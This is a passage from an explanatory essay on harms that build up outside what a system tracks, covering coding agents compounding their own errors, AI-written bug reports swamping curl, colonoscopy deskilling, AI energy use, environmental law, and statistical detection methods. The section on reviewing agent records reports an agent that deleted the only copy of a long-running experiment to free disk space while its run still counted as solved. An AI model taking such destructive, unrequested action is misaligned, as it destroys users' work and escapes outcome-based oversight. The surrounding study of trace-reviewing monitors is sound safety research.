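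The loss was concentrated in code that was already broken. Two-thirds of the agents' starting points failed a test from an earlier task. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Over three tasks, unnoticed errors caused the loss, and tangled code had no measurable effect.

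Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, including ones that run on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on longer sequences. They took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 projects. Each request started from whatever code the previous one had left, and nobody told the agents whether their earlier work was correct. On average, agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains.

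A constant, independent error rate could produce that drop, so the drop alone doesn't show accumulation. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, only 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of 20-request chains would finish without an error. Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3% to 6% per request. At a constant rate in that range, 29% to 54% of chains would be error-free, close to the 28% to 56% observed for the ten agents.

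Claude Opus 5 completed fewer requests as earlier failures accumulated: 96% when no earlier request had failed, 92% after one failure, 86% after two and 61% after three or more. Harder projects could explain some of this decline, since they would cause failures both early and late. But agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they attempted the same requests on the developers' code than on the broken code. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was almost as good a base as the developers' code, with a difference of less than 4 percentage points for every model in that comparison.

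The errors also tended to persist. Only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again, and agents that reviewed finished code judged it correctly 53% of the time, little better than guessing. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team, found that agents failed to notice an earlier error in about 95% of the stages that followed it. Outside information helped somewhat. Agents completed 59% of chains instead of 51% when Cuadron and Gupta told them that a request had failed verification and allowed one repair.

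This is a clear case of feedback, with good experimental evidence that later requests fail because of errors that earlier ones introduced. But the benchmarks hide the tests for each change, whereas a real project would normally add them to its codebase and rerun them later, so the results apply to agents that work unattended with only the tests they can find or write. The results also concern later work by agents. For human developers, He and colleagues' results suggest that complexity itself slows work down.

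### The attention of maintainers

Open-source projects also depend on their maintainers' time. From April 2019, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Anyone could submit a report, but nothing in the submission process limited the total time maintainers would have to spend checking reports.

With AI, people could produce a plausible bug report with little effort. In January 2026, ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* described seven submissions to curl's program within sixteen hours and 20 since the start of the year. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in a blog post quoted by LWN's *Stenberg* that worthless submissions "take a serious mental toll to manage" and that disproving them sometimes takes a long time.

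The curl project first tried to control who submitted reports and how. According to LWN, it added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Stenberg banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of bad reports, but not by enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. According to the notice in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the rewards had given people too strong an incentive to invent problems. Ending them removed the financial incentive without trying to identify each bad report.

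Attention recovers with rest, so λ is above zero here, and strain builds up only when reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. Many reporters draw on the same attention, so a single bad report adds very little to the total strain. The strain eventually affects reporters too, and even honest ones stop receiving rewards.

The causal evidence comes mostly from one project's testimony. Twenty reports is a small number, and the published accounts don't measure the maintainers' workload before and after AI became common. AI has also helped curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. A ban on all AI-written reports would therefore have excluded useful ones.

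Before AI, the effort of writing a convincing report probably limited how many reports people sent. That limit would have protected the maintainers' time by accident, much as a cap on water use might protect the well, and it would have disappeared once AI made reports easy to write.

### What doctors can do without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Randomised trials tested whether doctors find more adenomas with the software running, but weren't designed to show whether regular use changes how well the same doctors perform without it.

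Budzyń and colleagues examined this in 2025 at four centres in Poland, in a study that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

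The study didn't assign patients or periods at random, so other changes could explain the drop. The review lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular concern because, once the software arrived, doctors used it for only some patients, and those they examined without it may have had fewer adenomas. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software's introduction were still only 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

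Even if the software caused the decline, data from two periods can't show that the decline accumulated. Skill might have dropped in the first week and then stayed constant, or it might still have been falling at the end.

A later trial found no lasting loss. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

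| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the software. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval and the Polish one overlap from 0.76 to 0.89, so a modest loss of skill would be consistent with both studies, although they count different things, which limits the comparison.

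The Polish doctors were also still using the software for other patients when they performed the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors no longer use the software. In the accumulation formula, this would mean that λ is above zero. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

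The Norwegian evidence is also limited. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and skills may change over several years for unrelated reasons. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. Unassisted detection in that study held steady after the software was introduced, but the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

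No study has established a level of skill below which harm begins, though a higher adenoma detection rate is associated with a lower risk of cancer after the examination. A loss of unassisted skill may have no visible effect until the software fails or the doctor moves to a clinic that doesn't have it. A gatekeeper that hands control to a person in an emergency would depend on the same kind of skill, which its world model might not track.

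### The energy used by one prompt

A single AI query uses too little energy to raise objections on its own. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Specialised AI chips accounted for 58% of this, and the host computers' processors and memory for another 25%.

A billion such prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, equivalent to a constant demand of 10 megawatts. This is only an illustration, because the median can't give Google's actual total. A small number of very long requests could use a large share of the energy without affecting the median, and the figure covers only text prompts.

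The result also depends on what the measurement includes. A narrower method that others had used would put Google's figure at 0.10 watt-hours, leaving out more than half of the energy. Google could measure the omitted energy, but anyone using the narrower method would have missed it in every prompt.

Electricity use is a flow, so it doesn't accumulate the way salt does. The lasting effects come from producing the electricity, for example when a power station emits carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere. These effects depend on the source of the power as well as the amount. Efficiency reduces the electricity used per prompt but not necessarily the total. If the energy per prompt halves while the number of prompts triples, total consumption rises by half.

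There is no specific limit above which one company's prompts become harmful, because the atmosphere receives emissions from everyone. There is also almost no feedback from these emissions to the assistant, since carbon dioxide from today's prompts doesn't make its next answer less accurate.

### How environmental law learned to count totals

Environmental regulators have faced this problem for decades. One new well may barely affect an aquifer, so an agency that reviews wells separately can approve every one until the aquifer runs dry. The remedy is *cumulative effects assessment*, in which the reviewer considers the combined effects of the project and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever is responsible for them. For the ten gardens, this would mean measuring the salt already in the well and adding the expected salt from all ten before approving another watering.

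In the United States, this kind of assessment developed under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain actions in advance. A 1977 executive order told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, to issue regulations for the whole government.

An assessment is weaker than a gatekeeper. NEPA doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option, so an agency can find that a total is too high and still approve the project. Even so, Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports many cases in which the process affected decisions by making agencies consider a project's design and the alternatives. An assessment is also limited to the quantities someone thinks to add up.

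Since 2025, the US government has removed much of this framework. President Trump revoked the 1977 order on his first day in office. In February 2025, CEQ issued an interim rule withdrawing its NEPA regulations, effective that April, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026 (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*). Individual agencies still had their own NEPA rules, but several narrowed those too.

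The Department of the Interior went furthest in cutting requirements on cumulative effects. In February 2026, it rescinded more than 80% of its National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) regulations, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. Its policies are now in a handbook, which it can change without formal rulemaking. The Department of Agriculture finished revising its regulations in April. The Sabin Center's *USDA Issues Final Rule Implementing Changes to NEPA Regulations* lists the department's three reasons: the Council on Environmental Quality's withdrawal of its own NEPA regulations, Congress's 2023 amendments to NEPA, and the recent Supreme Court decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

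The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents the changes as a way to make permits faster and simpler. Delay is a concern for gatekeepers too, because a list of other projects and possible effects has no natural end, and each addition takes time to study.

Interior's rule only removes the requirement to assess cumulative effects, so officials may still choose to do so. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that agency procedures from 2025 prohibit agencies from doing new research to complete a review. Reviewers following such procedures can count only effects that somebody has already studied. It is too early to tell how the changes have affected rivers, forests or air, but they show that people can deliberately remove a variable from an assessment years after learning to count it.

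### Known but uncounted

The table compares the five cases in which something built up or may have done so.

| What the check left out | Level at which harm begins | Feedback on what people were tracking | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's reputation | Google publishes limits for complaints | Yes, on delivery | Strong, since Google applies the penalty |
| Errors in agents' code | No single level | Yes, on later tasks | Strong, from paired experiments |
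| Maintainers' attention | Unknown | Yes, on the reward programme | Weak, mostly one project's account |
| Doctors' unassisted skill | Unknown | Only when the software is unavailable | Weak and mixed |
| Emissions from AI prompts | None for prompts alone | No | Strong for energy use, indirect for emissions |

At least some people knew of the variable in each of these cases. Google publishes its complaint limits, and some of the Spirit rover's programmers knew about the growing file map. According to the review that describes the Polish study, people had long discussed whether medical AI might weaken doctors' skills. But either nobody kept a count of the variable, or nobody was required to act on it.

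Errors in agents' code are a partial exception. Programmers know that code may contain unnoticed errors, so a team could track "undetected errors" as a category. But nobody can look up how many there are, and the agents didn't know which parts of their work were wrong. The demand on curl maintainers' time may be another partial exception. The maintainers would have known that reading reports takes time, but in 2019 they had little reason to expect a flood of reports that took almost no effort to produce.

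No wholly unknown variables appear in this list, but they aren't necessarily rare. Researchers can study a quantity only after someone has identified it and found a way to measure it. Until then, it may at most show up as an unexplained trend in something else. For instance, if detection rates fell in a hospital that kept no record of when its doctors used the software, the staff might blame the mix of patients.

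## How omitted variables can be discovered

Some omitted variables can be detected in data that the gatekeeper already collects. In the feedback case, the evening readings slowly drift away from the world model's predictions. In the no-feedback case, they never drift, so someone has to look beyond those readings to discover the omitted variable.

### Testing whether the past still matters

A *residual* is what the system observed minus what the world model predicted. Suppose the garden's model gives a best guess as well as a range, and its best guess is that the bed loses 3 litres a day. If the bed holds 20 litres after tonight's watering, the model predicts 17 litres tomorrow evening. If the bed then holds 16.5, the residual is −0.5 litres.

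If the state is complete, the present state and action contain everything about the past that can affect the next reading. This is the *Markov property*. Residuals will still vary with the weather, but nothing the system did last month will help predict them. Omitting salt from the state violates this property, because a bed watered from the tap for ten years loses a different amount of water from a fresh bed at the same level. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which a hidden variable links earlier readings to later ones even when the present reading is known.

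This gives a test:

1. For every evening, record the state, the action and the next reading.
2. Predict the next reading from the state and action alone, and subtract the prediction to get the residual.
3. On the earlier part of the record, fit one rule that predicts the residual from the present state and action, and another that also uses earlier ones.
4. Compare the two rules on the later part. If the one with history predicts better, the state is incomplete.

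*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) automates these steps. It uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to make the first prediction, then uses simple linear models to look for a pattern in the residuals. The score is the fraction of the remaining error that history removes. Mysore added hidden, persistent noise of known strength to six simulated control tasks. The score rose with the noise in 7 of 16 pairings of task and learning algorithm, mostly for tasks with many sensor readings.

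In 8 of the other pairings, the score moved the wrong way. The random forest was flexible enough to absorb the noise pattern in the simpler tasks, which left less for the second stage to find. An engineer who re-estimates the garden's daily loss every year makes the same mistake, and so does some standard monitoring software. The method in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) raises an alarm when residuals shift, then subtracts their new average from later residuals. That makes sense for finding motor faults despite drift, but in the garden it would keep removing the evidence of salt. Someone should at least log the corrections, so that a trend is visible if ten of them go in the same direction.

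Shi and colleagues choose how much history to include in the state by adding one past step at a time until their test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the state is complete. They applied this to eight weeks of hourly data on blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values (the chance of evidence this strong if the state were complete) were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068 for one to four hours of history. With a threshold of 0.01, they settled on four hours, and the treatment policy learned from four hours also had the best estimated value. At a threshold of 0.1, the test would have rejected four hours too. Passing the test means only that the data held no strong evidence that the state was incomplete.

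No fixed number of past steps can fully make up for a truly hidden variable. Shi and colleagues show this with a simulated tiger behind one of two doors, where an agent that listens hears the tiger behind the correct door 70% of the time. At a significance level of 0.1, their test detected missing information in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting, with up to ten steps of history included in the state. When they added the tiger's position to the state, detections fell to roughly the expected rate of false alarms.

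Salt is harder to discover than the tiger because it depends on every watering so far. Mysore's score uses two extra steps of history, and the salt level is practically the same on all three evenings. The total number of litres ever poured is a better predictor, and a running total for every type of action is easy to keep. But if the system pours about the same amount every evening, that total grows steadily over time, and so does the age of the moisture sensor. To separate the two effects, the gardener could water half the beds from the rain barrel and check whether only the tap-water beds drift.

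### A race between detection and the limit

Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the noise in one residual, and suppose the growing salt shifts the residual by 0.001σ per step. Over ten steps this is invisible. If an engineer fits a straight line through *n* residuals, the standard error of its slope is about σ√(12/*n*³). The drift equals three standard errors when

0.001σ = 3σ√(12/*n*³), so *n*³ = 108,000,000 and *n* ≈ 476

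After those 476 steps the residual has moved by less than half of σ in total.

The estimated slope varies, so at step 476 it has only an even chance of exceeding three standard errors. For a 98% chance, the engineer needs about 670 steps. Detection also takes longer when neighbouring days have similar weather. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.5 and fades over the following days, the 476 steps become about 690. An engineer who knows that the residuals averaged zero at the start can fit a line that starts at zero, and then 300 steps are enough.

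Whether this is soon enough depends on when *z* reaches its limit. Suppose that happens after *N* actions without any fading, and that at the limit the salt shifts the residual by *c* times σ. The drift per step is then *c*σ/*N*, and the slope reaches three standard errors at

*n* = (108*N*²/*c*²)<sup>1/3</sup>

This comes before the limit only if *N* is greater than 108/*c*².

| Actions until *z* reaches its limit | Detection if the shift at the limit is σ | Detection if the shift at the limit is 0.1σ |
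|---|---|---|
| 50 | action 65, too late | action 300, too late |
| 500 | action 300 | action 1,392, too late |
| 10,000 | action 2,210 | action 10,260, too late |
| 100,000 | action 10,260 | action 47,600 |

Slow accumulation is therefore easier to catch in time than fast accumulation, because it leaves more readings to average. A weak link between *z* and the readings is the biggest obstacle to timely detection. If the shift at the limit is ten times smaller, *z* must take a hundred times as long to reach the limit for detection to come first. In the no-feedback case, *c* is zero, so the accumulation is never detected.

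Better statistics can't do much about this. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) analyses a sudden jump instead of a slow drift. Its method's detection delay grows with the noise variance divided by the square of the jump size, so halving the jump makes the delay about four times as long. The paper proves that no method can do much better. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) finds the same inverse-square pattern for small jumps in simulations with messier data.

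More data helps more than better formulas. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) combines readings from many sensors when a new trend may have reached only some of them. If 100 gardens all drifted together and had independent weather, their average would reach three standard errors after about 103 steps instead of 476. Gardens in the same town share their weather, so the real gain would be smaller. Testing many quantities also creates false alarms. At three standard errors, a single check of 1,000 harmless quantities will flag about three of them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, and an alarm has to come early enough for something, such as a fallback controller, to respond.

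### Reconstructing the missing variable from data

An alarm shows that something is missing but not what it is. Several methods try to recover the variable itself.

*Delay embedding* uses past readings in place of unmeasured variables. For example, two photographs of a pendulum taken in quick succession show which way it is swinging, which a single photograph can't. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that for a typical deterministic system with *d* variables, 2*d* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the whole state, though in different coordinates.

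Suppose the bed loses exactly 3 − *z* litres a day, where *z* is the salt in suitable units. Then *z* can be found by subtraction from two readings and the amount poured between them. If weather randomly changes the daily loss by about 1 litre, it takes about 100 evenings to estimate *z* to within 0.1, and the salt keeps rising during that time. Takens' theorem also assumes that readings are exact and that the system's state stays within a bounded region, so it doesn't apply if a quantity grows forever. It covers only "typical" systems, which excludes those in which *z* never affects the reading.

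In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used video of nine real or simulated moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, to find how many variables describe each one. Each frame consists of 49,152 numbers, yet two variables describe a swinging pendulum completely. They trained a neural network with a narrow middle layer to predict the next two frames from the last two, then estimated the number of variables from the geometry of that layer's outputs. If these outputs, treated as points, lie on a surface of dimension *d*, the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* of any point grows like *r<sup>d</sup>*. A second network compressed the outputs to the estimated number of variables.

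The method correctly found four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. Chen and colleagues could translate these variables fairly well into angles and speeds, though they didn't correspond to them directly. Using labels for 30% of the data as training examples, they could estimate the rigid double pendulum's two angles from its four variables with an error of about 10 degrees.

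This method would have trouble with salt. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because in mechanics each position comes with a speed. Salt isn't paired with another variable in this way, so the rounding could drop it. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), rounds to the nearest whole number instead. A short recording would also show almost no change in the salt, so the network could treat it as a constant. The set of variables isn't unique either. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energy can describe it as well as its angle and speed can, so someone still has to work out that one of the numbers represents salt before setting a limit on it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden factors may leave information out of the frames.

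Causal discovery infers which quantities affect which others from patterns of correlation. For step-by-step data, Mysore's earlier *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for direct links between states two steps apart. Such a link shows that the present state alone isn't enough to predict the next one. Many causal discovery methods assume that the data include every common cause. Others, such as the fast causal inference algorithm of Peter Spirtes and colleagues, drop this assumption and can sometimes prove that a hidden common cause exists.

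Suppose the gardener also tracks wind, fertiliser and how yellow the leaves are, and finds that water loss and yellowing go up and down together. Wind affects daily water loss, so it would predict yellowing if water loss caused yellowing. Fertiliser affects yellowing, so it would predict water loss if yellowing caused the change in water loss. Neither prediction holds, so something outside the data must affect both. This argument requires at least two visible effects of the hidden variable and many independent observations. An accumulating variable provides few, because ten years of steadily rising salt is closer to one long observation than to 3,650 separate ones, and any two quantities that happen to rise over ten years will look related.

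### Reviewing records of what a system did

AI agents leave written records of their steps, which another model can read from beginning to end. The second model can detect something no engineer had turned into a variable, and it doesn't need a numerical residual to do so.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 such records and had people mark the first mistake in each run. The best of six leading models found that mistake in only 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Accuracy fell as the records got longer. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the purpose did better and also worked on scientific tasks it hadn't seen in training.

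The review can find damage that the outcome check misses. In one record, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run counted as solved because the outcome check covered only the project.

Judging a whole record is much easier than finding the fault in it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody had attacked the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for telling risky runs from safe ones, but 36 for naming the risky step and its exact type, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks.

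Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a reviewer can find accumulation. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from every path to a solution. An ordinary watering meets neither condition. The salt also builds up over thousands of separate runs, each with its own record, so a reviewer would need totals across runs.

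A more basic limit of records is that they contain only what somebody chose to record. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines a case where people choose between language models, and something unrecorded about each person affects both the choice and how well it turns out. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, experiments and simulated outputs are enough to determine how good each output is, and that the logs only make the estimate more precise. The garden log has the same problem if the gardener uses the tap only in hot weeks, because it then mixes the effects of salt with those of heat.

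### What the tracked data cannot show

A small system makes this limit exact. Let *x* be the litres in the bed just after each evening's watering, *a* the litres poured, and *z* the salt. In this garden, salt hardens the soil so that some water runs off, and the number *k* sets how strong that effect is:

*x′* = *x* − (3 + *kz*) + *a*

*z′* = *z* + 0.01*a*

The system always tops the bed up to 20 litres, so it pours exactly what the bed lost, and *x* is 20 every evening.

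If *k* is 0, the system pours 3 litres each time and *z* keeps rising by 0.03 every evening. In this no-feedback case, a fresh garden and a salty one always give the same readings, so no residual ever appears. Control engineers call such a *z* *unobservable*. Residual tests, delay embedding and causal discovery use only the readings and actions, so no improvement to these methods could tell the two gardens apart.

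If *k* is 1, the system has to pour 3 + *z* litres to keep the level at 20, so

*z′* = *z* + 0.01(3 + *z*) = 1.01*z* + 0.03

The *zero dynamics* of a system are what its other variables do while the output stays exactly on target. Here they are unstable, because the growth factor per evening, 1.01, is greater than 1. Starting from no salt, the system pours 3 × 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> litres after *n* evenings, an amount that doubles about every 70 evenings. Someone who watches only the level sees 20 every time and has no sign of a problem.

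The amounts poured reveal the problem, however. The world model expects the bed to lose 3 litres, so it predicts a level of 20 − 3 + *a*. The residual is 3 − *a*, which equals −*z*. A test that uses both actions and readings will therefore find the salt, but a dashboard that shows only how well the system meets its target will not. If nobody records the actions in a linear system, an observer can recover the hidden state from the outputs over time only if the zero dynamics are stable. *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Unknown Inputs*, by Zhang, Ayoub and Sundaram, cites this as a standard result.

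Zhang and colleagues also define a property that would exclude unlimited hidden growth: if the inputs and outputs stay bounded, the state must stay bounded too. In symbols, with *s* for the full state and *s*<sub>0</sub> for its starting value,

‖*s*‖ ≤ α<sub>1</sub>(‖*s*<sub>0</sub>‖) + α<sub>2</sub>(largest output so far) + α<sub>3</sub>(largest input so far)

The bars denote size, and each α is a fixed function that starts at zero and increases. The garden with *k* = 1 has the property because the first equation gives *z* = *x* − *x′* + *a* − 3, so *z* can't exceed 29 if the level stays between 10 and 30 and the pump delivers at most 12 litres. If the salt rises far enough, the pump reaches its maximum and the level visibly drops. With *k* = 0 the property fails, because *z* grows without limit while the level stays at 20 and the pump delivers only 3 litres.

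For a large class of linear systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that it fails exactly when the output misses a component of the state that grows by itself, or one that keeps its value and that the inputs can change. The second kind resembles the harmful omitted variable described earlier, which actions change and which keeps the change. In one of their examples, the output only alternates between 0 and 2/11 while a hidden component rises by half a unit per step on average.

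Even when the property holds, a bounded variable can be above its limit, as salt was when 1% faded between actions and the total levelled off at twice the limit. The guaranteed bound can also be too loose to use. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, when the starting state, inputs and outputs all have size at most 1, the property guarantees only that the state eventually stays below about 75. Checking the property requires the equations for *z*, so nobody can check it for a variable that nobody has thought of. Once someone has suggested salt, the property becomes useful for finding which sensor is missing. A salt meter in the well would make *z* part of the output.

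### Looking beyond the tracked data

Someone must first suggest salt as a possible missing variable. An obvious start is to ask a language model, since these models are trained on a great deal of text about soil and water, though the published tests are old and not very encouraging. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked models to identify confounders, variables that affect both a treatment and its outcome, in the well-known Coronary Drug Project study. The models were only slightly more likely to pick variables that experts had chosen than ones the experts had rejected, and their answers changed with the order of the options.

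*Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) reports better results from a test in which two variables were removed from a causal diagram and models chose a missing one from a list. Most models did much better than chance on the larger diagrams. But the diagram showed where the gap was and the list included the right answer, while a world model that leaves out salt provides neither clue.

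Both papers tested models that are now at least two years old. Even a mediocre source of ideas could be useful here, since a wrong suggestion wastes only one measurement. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes a revised world model as a program, a verifier checks it for inconsistencies, and the language model tries again. The verifier can find a contradiction in the program, but someone has to use a salt meter to find out whether salt really reaches the well.

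People's behaviour can also point to a missing variable. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a person packing boxes opens a second box when there is still room on top of the first. The extra step looks wasteful under a robot's model that leaves out fragility. Their algorithm searches for the smallest additions to the model that would make the person's plan the best one available. It prefers small additions because infinitely many models fit the same behaviour. In simulated tests, plans that allowed for these additions succeeded more often.

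A gardener who carries buckets of rainwater past a working tap would give the same sort of clue, even in the no-feedback case. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the missing feature isn't part of the goal. That assumption fails here because the goal is clean well water. Their algorithm might infer instead that tap water harms the plants, and asking the gardener would be a quicker way to learn the real reason.

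Engineers have a more systematic way of asking, the *hazard and operability study*, which chemical companies began to use in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant pipe by pipe with a list of prompts such as "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as". For the garden hose, "as well as" would lead the team to ask what else arrives with the water, such as salt. To find what accumulates, it helps to also ask what removes each thing on the resulting list. Roots remove water, but the team would find nothing that removes salt. The study needs no data and can be done before the first watering. However, it depends on what the team knows, and a thorough team will list many effects, only a few of which matter.

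Reports from affected people work in the no-feedback case because the neighbour drinks from the well whether or not the model includes the well. But these reports come late. If each watering adds 0.02 to a total whose limit is 1, and salt takes 20 waterings to reach the well, another 0.4 is already on its way when the neighbour first complains. People also report only what they can notice and connect to the system, and they need someone to report it to. A channel open to everyone can itself become an overloaded resource, as curl's did.

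A long trial can reveal an effect before it reaches everyone, and would probably have caught the Spirit rover's fault. An operator could run one garden a few years ahead of the rest, or speed up the trial by watering ten times as often. Speeding up distorts the result, because effects have less time to fade between actions. With the 3% fading used earlier, the total would approach 6.6 instead of 0.67, so the trial would show a harm that normal use never causes. A faster trial could also miss a real harm, if the salt needs five years to seep down to the well.

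A trial also reveals only what somebody measures in it. One way around this is to list many measurable quantities and measure a random sample of them, regardless of which ones people think matter. If 2% of the quantities on the list drift because of the system, measuring 100 of them gives an 87% chance of catching at least one. The chance of catching salt in particular is only 10% if the list has 1,000 entries. Random measurement is therefore better at estimating how much a world model leaves out than at finding any one variable. If an operator measures 60 randomly chosen quantities and none of them drifts, at most about 5% of the list is likely to be drifting, though quantities that aren't on the list could still be drifting undetected.

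### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Reports also allow an estimate of how much is still to come. Suppose an operator with many gardens has received 400 reports of problems and sorted them by kind, and 12 kinds have occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of reports) = 12/400 = 3%

Twelve of the 400 reports, or 3%, are of a kind that appears in none of the other 399. Each of these would have surprised someone who had seen only the others.

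Alan Turing developed Good-Turing estimation while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of animals belong to species they haven't recorded. Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. An estimate of 3% means that the next new kind should turn up after about 33 more reports. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has found no errors, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one.

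The mean squared error of the estimate is below 1/*n*. With 400 reports, the typical error is therefore less than 5 percentage points, which is a loose bound when the estimate is 3%, though *STADS* notes that the method usually performs close to the best possible. A 1956 extension by Good and Toulmin predicts how the chance of something new will change as more reports arrive, but *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) points out that it can give impossible values when the extra reports far outnumber the existing ones.

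None of these formulas measures severity. They use only how often each kind of problem has occurred, so a squeaking valve counts the same as an undrinkable well. The unseen 3% might consist entirely of squeaks, or it might include a problem that turns up once in ten thousand reports and ruins the water for the whole street.

The estimate also assumes that future reports will resemble past ones, which is wrong for anything that accumulates. While the salt is below its limit, the chance of a complaint about salty water is zero, so 400 reports from those years include no such complaints. The operator could recalculate the estimate every month from the latest reports, but it would change only after people began to taste the salt.

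## Bounding totals without naming every variable

The gardener may find the salt too late or not at all. An operator can still try to limit the effects of unknown variables by making the verifier allow for unidentified influences, by capping how much the system may do in total, or by stopping it at intervals and starting afresh. All of these can work without anyone identifying *z*, but someone has to know something about it, such as how far one action can move it.

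### Allowing for any influence within a range

Overapproximation helps in the feedback case, where salt or something else outside the model changes how much water the bed loses. The engineers replace the unknown effect with a number *w*, which can lie anywhere between −*W* and *W* and can differ from one evening to the next:

*x′* = *x* + *a* − (usual loss of 2 to 5 litres) + *w*

The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every combination of usual loss and *w*. The proof applies whatever causes *w*, and however many causes there are, provided their combined effect stays within the range. An engineer can therefore make the model a sound abstraction by choosing a range wide enough to include the effects of what the model leaves out.

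The drawback is that the verifier approves fewer plans. An example is the earlier plan to start from 18 litres and pour 4 every evening without looking at the sensor.

| *W* | Daily loss the verifier allows for | Possible levels after two evenings | Longest plan it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 5 litres | 16 to 22 | 6 evenings |
| 1 | 1 to 6 litres | 14 to 24 | 4 evenings |
| 2 | 0 to 7 litres | 12 to 26 | 2 evenings |

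Here the range of possible levels widens by the same amount each evening. It widens faster in a system where small differences grow. If each step adds 0.5 litres to the range and also increases its existing width by 10%, the range fills a 20-litre band by step 17. Without the 10% growth, it fills the band at step 40.

A policy that reads the sensor avoids most of this. With *W* at 2, topping up to 20 litres gives readings between 13 and 20 every evening, so the verifier can still approve the policy for all time. When measurements are frequent, overapproximation loses little precision, at least for the quantities the system measures.

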